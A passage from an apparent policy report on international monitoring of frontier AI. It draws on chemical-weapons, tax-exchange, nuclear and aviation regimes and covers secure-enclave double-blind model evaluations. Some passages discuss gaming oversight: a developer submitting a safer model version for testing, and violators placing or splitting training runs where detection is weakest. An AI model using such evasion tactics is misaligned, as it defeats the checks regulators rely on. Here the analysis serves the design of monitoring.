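The Paris signatories made a similar distinction when they agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. The text from the Government of the Netherlands does not define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can decide for itself. It also suggests that the shared public repository could include red-teaming protocols, which are plans for trying to make a model misbehave. Canada signed the declaration, but the Canadian institute would keep some of these protocols from the public.

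Withholding results can also reveal which models are dangerous. If institutes published details only when a model did badly at biology, hostile readers could infer from their silence which models to try, while other governments would still not know how serious the danger was. The Frontier Model Forum would let evaluators publish an overall risk level even when they withhold the details. Doing so for every model would reveal little more to an attacker and would help everyone else prepare.

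### The chemical weapons treaty's confidentiality rules

Chemical weapons inspectors can see private firms' production methods and customer lists, so the treaty needed strict rules on secrecy from the start. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the duties of the organisation and its members. A more detailed OPCW policy (2017) has three levels of classification, which the table shows with possible AI equivalents.

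| Level | Damage from a leak | Typical contents | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on verification, routine correspondence | A country's total number of chips |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished technical information | Chip register for each site |
| Highly protected | Serious | Samples, site plans, customer lists | Data-centre wiring plans, ways past a model's safeguards |

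The state that supplies confidential information chooses its confidentiality level. If it does not, the organisation's Director-General sets a provisional level and consults the state. Because national systems differ, the policy requires recipients to protect a document at least as well as their own information of comparable sensitivity. A state that protects its own information poorly could therefore follow this rule and still leak what it receives.

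Each job at the organisation has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see, and staff can see it only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex separately forbids them to disclose what they learned, with no stated end date. The organisation must notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. An AI inspectorate would need similar rules, because its engineers might well leave for jobs at the companies they had inspected.

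Much of the protection comes from collecting less information. Inspectors may request only what their task requires and may not record unrelated things they see. Plans and photographs can stay locked at the plant. Where possible, headquarters stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

The treaty also allows governments to use the information they receive only in connection with their rights and duties under it. A similar AI rule would bar a government from passing another country's chip register to its own cloud companies or using it to plan export controls.

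Limits on disclosing shared information are hard to enforce unless someone can trace a leak. An AI regime could send files over an encrypted network and log everyone who opens or copies them. If a newspaper then published a file that only 12 people had opened, investigators could start with those 12. But the log would not record someone who photographed a colleague's screen.

Under the annex, the Director-General must investigate promptly if a member alleges a breach or there is sufficient evidence of one. Staff who leak information face discipline and, in serious cases, the loss of their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so AI developers, whose secrets may be worth billions, would probably want another source of compensation before they let inspectors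 in.

### Tax authorities check the safeguards first

Any member of the chemical weapons treaty receives other members' declarations, and has to explain how it protects them only if asked. Tax authorities check more before they share information. Under a standard that the OECD developed with the G20, they exchange data each year on the financial accounts that foreign taxpayers hold. By November 2025, tax authorities in 116 jurisdictions (countries and territories with their own tax systems) had begun these exchanges, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). In 2024, they shared data on over 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion.

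The Global Forum, which monitors the standard, reviews a jurisdiction's laws and working practices for protecting data before the jurisdiction can receive any. OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2024 Update* (2024) explains that the forum reviews them again once exchanges begin and has adopted a framework for a third round of reviews. If reviewers find a substantive problem, the jurisdiction must fix it to start or keep receiving data. The forum also has a procedure for responding to breaches. All jurisdictions send their data through the same transmission system, so security in transit does not depend on each tax office building its own system.

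Some jurisdictions therefore send data without receiving any. In 2019 Switzerland received data from 12 jurisdictions and sent them nothing. Four of them, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, had chosen not to receive data. The other eight, including Bulgaria, Curaçao, Cyprus and Romania, did not yet meet the confidentiality requirements. Hackers had stolen records on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency that summer. The tax news service Orbitax reports that Switzerland has since added Curaçao to its two-way exchanges.

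A worldwide total is harder to establish. The main table in the 2024 update counts the partners each jurisdiction sends data to, but not how many of them send data back. The forum also keeps its confidentiality reviews secret. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information*, a live list of exchange relationships, shows non-reciprocal jurisdictions only as senders.

An AI regime could adopt the same order, so that a new member would declare its chips immediately but see other members' registers only after passing a security review. This would give it a strong reason to improve its security, though it might also put some states off joining. Urgent warnings should be an exception, because a country that fails the review may still have a data centre under attack, and other members need it to respond.

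### Checking a claim without seeing the data

A state cannot leak what it never receives. Confidential computing lets two parties run a program on their combined secrets and see only the result. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and a tester can use one:

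1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. The chip signs a code calculated from the software in the enclave. Any change to the software changes the code.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the code with the one for the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in its model and the tester its questions, over encrypted links.
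5. The enclave runs the program that both parties approved, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A monitoring regime could use the same method to compare a chip maker's delivery list with a country's register. The enclave would release only the serial numbers of delivered chips that are missing from the register. The chip maker would not learn where the other chips are, and the country would not learn who the chip maker's other customers are.

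Members would still have to limit the number of questions. Suppose someone could keep asking whether a site has more than a given number of chips. Each answer would halve the range of possible totals, so 20 answers would be enough to find the exact number at a site with up to a million chips.

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested this approach with the British institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test, which used an enclave on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of one of its own secret models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the program took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and most of the remaining time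 was spent getting people to agree on what to run.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out. It did not protect any real secrets, as OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and the outside researcher could see the model's full design. It also left open whether the method works on large clusters, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. The pilot used five rows of data and one chip, which is weak support for Harack's claim that the approach "could be applied at scale today".

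A test with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The Singapore institute and AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, each put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model whose weights are secret. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, and Singapore tried to elicit content that would be harmful in its society. The test kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the testers.

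This is much stronger evidence, but Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge important limits. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the enclave's signature, so the testers had to trust Google more than is ideal. The model also ran on a single H100, while Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11.

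An enclave also cannot prove by itself that the developer loaded the model it sells. The developer could submit a safer version for testing, so testers would need a way to check that the tested weights match the ones customers use.

The method protects secrets only if the cloud provider and the hardware maker do not work together to break it. China is unlikely to accept that assumption about an American cloud running on Intel and Nvidia chips. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Harack's proposal for more sensitive secrets, a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, is still only an idea.

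### Could powerful members use secrecy to keep others uninformed?

When a government refuses to share a file because the recipient's security is weak, the recipient cannot tell whether the government has a good reason or is hiding an awkward finding. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the British institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. It also reports that governments elsewhere do not want to depend on classified American assessments. Thurnherr's scheme would do little to help those governments before a model's release, when they would have the most time to prepare.

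Tax exchange also gives some support to this objection. The United States has exchanged account data under its own system since 2015. The OECD notes that the United States acknowledges in its main agreements that it still needs to match what its partners send. The partners presumably accept the imbalance because their banks could otherwise face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. Bargaining power can evidently produce one-way exchange even when no state has failed a security review.

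The chemical weapons treaty shows how to limit such abuse. Members routinely receive the declarations and general verification reports they need to be assured of one another's compliance, however highly these are classified. Even Somalia, which had no national authority in July 2025, is entitled to them. A state is not allowed to use classification to hide a violation. But the organisation can edit inspection reports into a less sensitive form before passing them on, so members may not all see the same evidence.

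Security reviews can also help weaker members obtain information, because partners have less reason to refuse a country that has passed. The tax news site RegFollower reports that developing countries now receive data on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion. That is nearly a third of the number of accounts exchanged in 2024.

An AI regime could guarantee every member at least national chip totals, inspectors' conclusions about violations, the overall risk level of tested models and urgent warnings. Members that pass a security review would get more. An independent panel should run the review, so that a state cannot withhold awkward information by failing the state that asks for it. If a member still could not see a file, it could ask the inspectorate to read the file and check whether the published conclusion was fair. The strongest states would probably try to keep the guaranteed minimum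 small, since some of it would eventually leak.

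## How weak participation damages the whole regime

Members can protect their secrets from a careless partner by sending it less information. This doesn't help when a partner monitors its own territory poorly, because the other members depend on what it finds there.

States fail a regime in four main ways. Inability means a state would perform its duty but lacks the laws, staff or territorial control to do so. Neglect means it could perform the duty but doesn't. Deception means it only pretends to perform the duty, for example by leaving a data centre off its register. Absence means it never joined or has left.

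Ukraine is a clear case of inability. At the IAEA's board meeting in June 2026, the EU (2026) regretted that the agency had again been unable to draw its "broader conclusion" for Ukraine. This is the agency's strongest finding, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency had drawn it for 75 states. Conditions outside Ukraine's control stopped inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared, but they found no sign of a weapons effort. The Soviet Union is the classic case of deception. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

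| Kind | What other members see | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Late, partial or missing reports | The state explains the gap and accepts help |
| Neglect | Late, partial or missing reports | It has the staff and money, and does similar work on time for other purposes |
| Deception | Often complete and punctual reports | Inspections, whistleblowers, other states' records |
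| Absence | No reports, and no duty to send any | Only public sources and intelligence |

A state that cheats carefully will often have a better reporting record than an honest state whose ministry has two employees. If a regime judged members by whether they reported on time, it would suspect the wrong ones.

### Violators choose the weakest site

Suppose a violator could carry out a forbidden training run in any of ten states. Nine have good authorities that would detect it with a probability of 0.9, and the tenth would detect it with a probability of 0.2. The average looks respectable:

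(9 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.83

But a violator who knows the ten states will go to the tenth and face a risk of 0.2. If d₁ to dₙ are the detection rates in all the states it could use, then:

risk of detection = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

This affects which improvements are worth funding. Raising the nine good states from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the average to 0.91 without changing the violator's risk of being caught. Raising the tenth state to 0.5 adds only 0.03 to the average but more than doubles that risk. The weakest state may also determine whether anyone cheats. If the violator gains 30 from an undetected run and loses 70 if caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever the risk is below 0.3. The regime then deters the run in the nine good states but not in the tenth.

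The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the general pattern in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined an island where each citizen builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the height of that dike determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer contrasted such "weakest-link" goods with goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, and with "best-shot" goods, for which only the best single contribution counts.

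AI monitoring has elements of all three. Keeping forbidden runs out of every country is a weakest-link task. Shipping records are cumulative, since each port's data makes them more complete. Discovering that a model can hack into power stations is closer to a best-shot task, because one good institute can warn everyone even if institutes elsewhere are poor.

Even for hidden training runs, the lowest detection chance among members is sometimes the wrong figure to use. A violator may not know which state is weakest. If it guesses right half the time and otherwise picks a state that monitors well, its chance of being caught is 0.55 (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9). The weak state may also lack the chips or power for the run. A government that breaks the agreement for its own military will probably do so at home, where it controls the guards, so lax hosts mostly help states whose own territory is closely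 watched and companies that want to escape their regulators. Other members can also watch the weak state. If satellites and trade records would independently reveal half of the runs there, the chance of detection rises from 0.2 to 0.6 (1 − 0.8 × 0.5).

Splitting a training run between countries can raise or lower a violator's risk of being caught. If detecting either part would expose the whole run, splitting it between a state with a 0.2 chance of detection and another with a 0.9 chance raises the overall risk to 0.92. But each part may fall below the reporting threshold, leaving neither authority with anything to report. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from detecting a hidden cluster. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.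 If that assumption holds, checks have to cover small sites too.

Some of this movement already happens with chips, which smugglers have routed to China through third countries. Nobody has yet documented a developer moving a training run abroad to escape monitoring, presumably because so little monitoring exists.

### What a quiet year tells the other members

A government that suspects a violation wants to know how much to relax if the regime reports nothing. Suppose it puts the chance of a forbidden run at 10%, and the regime raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If d is the chance that the regime would detect a real run, Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that remains after a year without an alarm:

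0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95]

An alarm changes the suspicion too, and the same rule gives these results:

| Result | Detection rate 0.9 | Detection rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 10% falls to 1.2% | 10% falls to 8.6% |
| Alarm | 10% rises to 67% | 10% rises to 31% |

When checks are poor, a government has much less reason to be reassured by a quiet report or worried by an alarm. It would take about 13 quiet reports in a row from the weak system to reassure a government as much as one from the good system, even if each report were independent of the others. Reports from an authority that cannot enter military sites would not be fully independent, because the authority would be unable to see inside the same sites every year.

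The nine good states from the earlier example do not improve the figure of 8.6%. If the violator would certainly have gone to the tenth state, the other nine would have had nothing to find whether or not a violation took place, so a quiet year across the whole regime is no stronger evidence of compliance than a quiet year in the weakest member a violator could use.

These probabilities are invented. No one has measured a detection rate for AI monitoring, and governments would argue about each member's rate. But the direction of the result does not depend on the exact numbers.

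### Why careful members may stop trying

On Hirshleifer's island, the lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected from flooding, so nobody gains from building a higher one. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game like this in 1990. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. Payoffs rose with the group's lowest effort and fell with the player's own, and everyone would have earned most if all had chosen 7. In every group of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort fell to 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7. Unlike governments, the players could not talk to each other, but the result suggests that a monitoring deal between two states may hold up better than one among thirty.

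Governments also reduce their participation to punish one another, as happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and how Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but each had lost much of its ability to check that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

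The United States, a state with ample capacity, was the first to leave the Iran nuclear deal, withdrawing in 2018 and reimposing sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, according to IAEA reports, but began to reduce its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Iran had its own reasons, but this sequence fits the idea that states perform burdensome duties partly in exchange for what others do.

Large treaties seem less fragile. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, although 26 of its members have no implementing law or have not reported one. States probably retaliate when a rival's failure threatens them directly, but do little when a distant country with no chemical industry has not passed the law. A small country that hosts 50,000 AI chips would fall between these two cases.

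### Accusations that nobody can settle

In 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency cancelled a planned check of the plant's design that June, the same month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 2 February 2026 Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that applying them would be inconsistent with its essential security (IAEA, 2026). The agency repeated its request four days later. In a later text for its governing board, the IAEA (2026) treated nearly a year without access to Iran's enriched uranium as both a proliferation concern and a compliance issue. The plant was still uninspected in mid-November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

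Iran's answer is partly that it can't comply and partly that it won't. Some of this may be sincere, since a bombed site can be dangerous and a government that has just been attacked has reason to fear visitors who record where things are. But a government hiding uranium could give the same answer. Refusal is evidence of guilt only if a guilty state is more likely to refuse than an innocent one. If it is twice as likely, a 10% suspicion of guilt rises to 18%. If any state would refuse after such an attack, the suspicion stays at 10%, and governments that started with different suspicions have no reason to converge.

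A similar dispute over AI could arise after a cyberattack on a data centre. The host state might say that the logs had been lost and that it could not safely admit foreign inspectors. Other members would have to decide how long to accept that explanation while the chips kept running.

Settling such disputes requires a forum that works. The Biological Weapons Convention's annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day because Russia repeated procedural objections it had raised in the two previous years (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). A working group trying to strengthen the convention decides by consensus, so one member can delay fixes to rules that all the others find too weak.

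Weak members can also strengthen opposition to the regime inside other countries. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how opponents of a test ban used real but uncertain methods of evasion, such as muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. They chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of evasion disqualified the treaty. A poorly run authority in one member state would give opponents of an AI agreement an easier argument, because they could name a specific country where cheating might go undetected.

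### Biological weapons: forms that few people read

The records of three treaties allow a partial test of these claims. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been committed to exchanging annual forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The convention has no inspectors, and the support unit that collects the forms has four staff.

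Participation is poor but improving. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, about 60% of the members at the time. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 members had filed that year's form, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit's chief said in a talk that August, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), that the number of members that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and the number filing by the April deadline had risen from 39 to 67. Only 63 had filed in each of the past six years.

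More states have filed each year, even though dozens never have, which counts against the idea that careful members soon give up. But the forms take little work compared with admitting inspectors to a data centre. A third of the officials surveyed at a 2024 workshop said they spent more than two weeks on them, which is a nuisance for a small ministry.

The same survey suggests that the gaps have caused little alarm because few officials regularly read the forms that do arrive. Of the roughly 60 national officials who answered, 29% never looked at other states' forms, 30% hardly did, and only 7% did so regularly. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access among the reasons the forms have achieved less than they might. About 65% of the forms submitted in 2025 were open only to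 other governments.

The record shows that a reporting system can produce little confidence, but nobody measured confidence before and after, so it is unclear whether weak participation destroyed any that once existed. The unit's chief also stressed that the forms are not a means of judging compliance.

A stronger argument for the convention is that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) makes this point and gives the convention much of the credit. States can evidently show restraint even when monitoring is poor. But the temptation to cheat on an AI treaty would probably be greater. Germs are awkward weapons that many armies did not much want, while governments and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get better AI models.

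### Nuclear material: states without a conclusion

A small quantities protocol is an agreement that relieves a state with little or no nuclear material of most of its safeguards duties. Under the original version, the state does not have to send the IAEA a first report on all its material, and the agency cannot exercise its right to check. The agency therefore cannot verify that the state has little enough material to qualify for the exemption.

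In 2005 the IAEA's board adopted a stricter version and asked states to switch. Many were slow to do so, and 31 states still had the original text in September 2020. That number fell to 18 in June 2024 (IAEA, 2024) and 13 a year later, when another 86 states had the revised version (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

For years the IAEA drew annual conclusions even about states with the original protocol, but it has now stopped. For 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) confirms that the agency still could not draw conclusions for the remaining states in June 2026.

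Of the three records, this one comes closest to showing that weak participation reduced a regime's credibility. The inspectors decided that a report showing nothing unusual in these states no longer meant anything. But the damage was limited, because the agency draws its conclusions state by state and went on doing so for the other 175. Its reports contain no evidence that governments trusted those conclusions less because 15 were missing. These states also had little nuclear industry, so the missing conclusions mattered less to other members than a missing conclusion about Japan would have.

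A country can outgrow such an exemption. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, gave up the original protocol only in the year to June 2025. Countries can acquire AI chips much faster than reactors. If an AI regime excused states with few chips from reporting, a state could lease land for a giant data centre, fill it with chips and rent it out before the next review of its exemption. The exemption would have to end automatically when the chips arrived, and someone other than the exempt state would have to detect them.

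### Climate reports: late for many reasons

The Paris climate agreement required its members to send their first transparency reports by 31 December 2024. These cover national emissions and progress towards the targets each country set for itself. Fewer than half of the roughly 195 parties met the deadline, though more than 100 had reported by late 2025. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

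The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, so some of the missing reports were not late. Others came late from governments that had to assemble data from many ministries for the first time. Reports were often late even though they disclose no military secrets. This suggests that an AI regime should expect honest members to submit some declarations late and should not treat each late declaration as a warning sign.

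It is almost impossible to tell from this record whether late reports have reduced confidence in the agreement, because confidence also depends on how ambitious the targets are, on disputes over money and on the departure of the United States, which took effect in January 2026. Outsiders can also partly replace a missing report, because they can infer a good deal about a country's emissions from its fuel sales. When the United States did not submit its annual emissions inventory in April 2025, an environmental group obtained the document under freedom-of-information law and published it, but few countries would release a register of AI chips under such a law.

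### Do states fail because they can't comply or because they don't want to?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to unclear treaty language, a lack of money or administrative skill, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. Punishment does little about any of these causes. On this view, a regime should clarify its rules, ask states to explain their problems and help solve them.

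George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was generally high because most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart greatly from what they would otherwise do, and argued that the deeper a treaty is, the more a state gains by cheating and the more punishment is needed to stop it. A good record under shallow treaties would then be little evidence of how states behave under deep ones.

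The biological weapons forms fit the first account fairly well. The support unit heard that national officials often had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries, lacked staff, or did not know the subject. About half of those surveyed said they needed guidance or considerable help, and 42% had done the job for only one or two years. But Downs and his colleagues could fairly reply that filling in a form is very shallow cooperation. The Soviet programme fits their account better, because the Soviet Union had the scientists and lawyers to comply but wanted the weapons.

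In AI, the likely cause of non-compliance probably depends on the duty. A country with six foreign-owned data centres gains little by misreporting how many chips they contain, so if its figures are wrong, the first suspicion should be a shortage of engineers. If a leading developer's home government had to halt a training run worth billions while fearing that a rival would continue, its duty would be deep in the sense Downs and his colleagues meant, and help would do little to make it comply.

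Some cases fall between these because the state benefits from its own incapacity. A government that earns money from data centres may keep its authority at three staff for years because the operators prefer it that way. Each missed deadline then has an innocent explanation, even though the government chose to leave the authority short of staff. The two theories recommend different responses to such a government, and late reports alone are not enough evidence to choose between them.

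### Does it matter what small states do?

A sceptic could still argue that weak members hardly matter for AI, because the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. On this view, a regime should monitor only those two countries and a handful of cloud companies.

The IAEA's practice gives some support to this approach, because the agency also spreads its effort unevenly. For each state, it estimates how long every route to nuclear material for a weapon would take. It groups the routes into up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and gives the shorter routes more checks. By mid-2025 the agency had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states. An AI regime could likewise put most of its inspectors where most of the chips are.

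But the remaining 18% comes to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, 120 times what the 96-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Many countries with no developer of their own could host a run of that size, and a foreign customer could rent the chips within days. The IAEA's method would count these countries as short routes even though they have almost no AI industry.

The sceptic's argument is stronger for the very largest models. A training run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 750,000 H100s for 96 days, which is a fifth of all the compute outside the United States and China. A violator could not easily gather that much compute in lax countries without someone noticing the purchases, the electricity demand or the missing capacity. Small hosts therefore matter more for a treaty with a fixed or low threshold than for one that covers only frontier models.

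Countries also matter for reasons other than hosting chips. Some ship chips onwards, as the gaps in Malaysia's trade figures suggest. Others register the companies that buy the hardware or arrange the loans, and only those countries can find out who really owns them. Daley treats his two-country agreement as a simplification and says a real one would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and parts of distributed training runs. Such states need only a narrow set of abilities. A state whose port handles servers, for example, needs good customs records but not an institute that tests models.

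### A regime without the United States or China

Neither government has joined the autumn's declarations on frontier safety, so a regime might well start without one or both. The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose again that a government puts the chance of a forbidden run at 10%, that members detect 90% of the runs on their own territory, and that nobody detects runs in absent states. If violations occur in proportion to each country's compute, a quiet year has this effect:

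| Absent | Share of compute covered | Suspicion after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 1.2% |
| China | 90% | 2.2% |
| United States | 28% | 8.0% |
| Both | 18% | 8.9% |

The figure for a regime without China is too optimistic. Members would worry about China more than its share of compute implies, and companies that could choose their location would go where there were no inspections. The United States would also be unlikely to accept inspections for long while its main rival had none. Without the United States, the remaining members could hardly tell whether a forbidden run was under way somewhere in the world.

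A regime without the United States and China could still be useful for narrower purposes. Members could count the chips on their own soil, including those that American companies own. They could test the downloadable models that many of their businesses rely on. The best of these models are Chinese. Members could also warn each other about incidents. Their inspectors would get practice, and the United States and China would have tested procedures to follow if they joined later.

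Members could also pool supply-chain records to estimate the absent states' compute, as the San Francisco group could for China. The best records on the United States would come from chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea and from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their governments would take some risk in sharing these records, because American companies design most of the chips and Washington could retaliate. China would object to Taiwan's membership of any treaty between states.

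Treaties sometimes outlast the departure of a great power. No country followed the United States when it first left the Paris agreement in 2020. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but about 160 states still kept to it for a quarter of a century. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided they needed mines and left between December 2025 and February 2026. Most of the other members stayed. The members most likely to leave a treaty over a great power's absence are those that feel most threatened by that power, and in AI these could include states with advanced developers of their own.

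The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 shows how much monitoring can go on without the great powers' full consent. It has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Its organisation still runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests even though North Korea never signed. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. Foreign monitoring stations would not detect a training run or the theft of a model, so an AI regime would have to infer training runs from satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments.

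## Assessing members and helping those that fall short

A regime can make allowances for its weak members only if it knows which ones they are. To find out, it can ask each government to score itself, send officials from other governments to review it, or have an outside body audit it. No known programme assesses how well states can monitor AI, but health, finance and aviation regimes have used these methods for years.

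### Countries that score themselves

The International Health Regulations require every country to report each year on how well it could detect and handle an outbreak. The current form has 35 indicators, from laboratory testing to the work of the national contact office. Officials rate their country from 1 to 5 on each, and each level is worth 20 points. The process is cheap, and 184 of 196 countries reported in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Indicator*, a guide to the data. The global average for 2024 was 64 out of 100, according to a WHO database.

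In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO added a voluntary check called a joint external evaluation. The country first scores itself, and then outside experts visit and publish a report with scores and priorities. The WHO recommends an evaluation every four or five years.

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score in 93 countries that had completed both in the same year. Self-scores averaged 20 points higher in 2016–2017, but 8 higher in 2018–2020 and 6 higher in 2022–2023. The gap was widest for countries with middling scores.

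The two methods may still agree less than these figures suggest. The last period includes only 22 evaluations, so the finding that 25 of 28 indicators no longer differed significantly is fairly weak evidence of agreement. Governments expecting outside experts that year also had a reason to rate themselves modestly, and the comparison leaves out countries that never invited experts. One of the three indicators that still differed was the work of the national contact office, which other countries depend on for warnings.

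External evaluations have biases too. The outcome depends on who is in the team, and there is no perfect measure to check it against. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who work for the WHO, suggest that outside experts often want proof that a capacity works, while officials may be satisfied if it exists.

Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, found that a higher level of human development roughly tripled the odds that a country would rate itself well above its external evaluators' rating. Civil liberties had no clear effect once they allowed for development. Their method somewhat exaggerates the effect of development, because they converted self-scores to a scale that starts at 0 while the evaluators' scale starts at 1, which shrinks the gap for the weakest countries. Even so, an AI regime would be unwise to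 accept a rich government's self-assessment unchecked.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise airlines, airports and pilots. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the method. Auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory on the evidence they find. Then:

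score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Questions about building aircraft do not apply to a country that builds none. An AI audit could likewise leave out model testing for a state that has no frontier developer and relies on other states' tests.

The average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, and reached 69% in 2025 according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The scores for each part of the system are more informative.

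| Part of the system | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

West and Central African countries have better aviation laws than the world average but are much worse at fixing the problems they find. A government can copy a law from a neighbour, but it has to train and keep its own inspectors, and 45% of states have not made sure they can do this. Laws are also easier to audit, because ICAO can check corrections to laws and written procedures from its headquarters but generally has to visit to see whether anyone follows them.

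Every question counts equally, so a state could score 90% and still fail all the questions about one essential power. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. The world average may also be too high, because ICAO has never audited six states, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

Scores can change a lot between audits. Of 89 repeat audits over ten years, 50 raised the state's score, by an average of 21 points, and 39 lowered it, by an average of 15. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026. However, the second score came from a mission to confirm that Nigeria had corrected known faults, and such a mission is less likely than a full audit to find new ones.

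An AI regime would need to update its assessments more often. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), warns that annual certificates for AI systems quickly become outdated because models now change weekly. An assessment of a small national authority could become outdated just as fast if the authority's only two engineers resigned.

### Separate marks for laws and results

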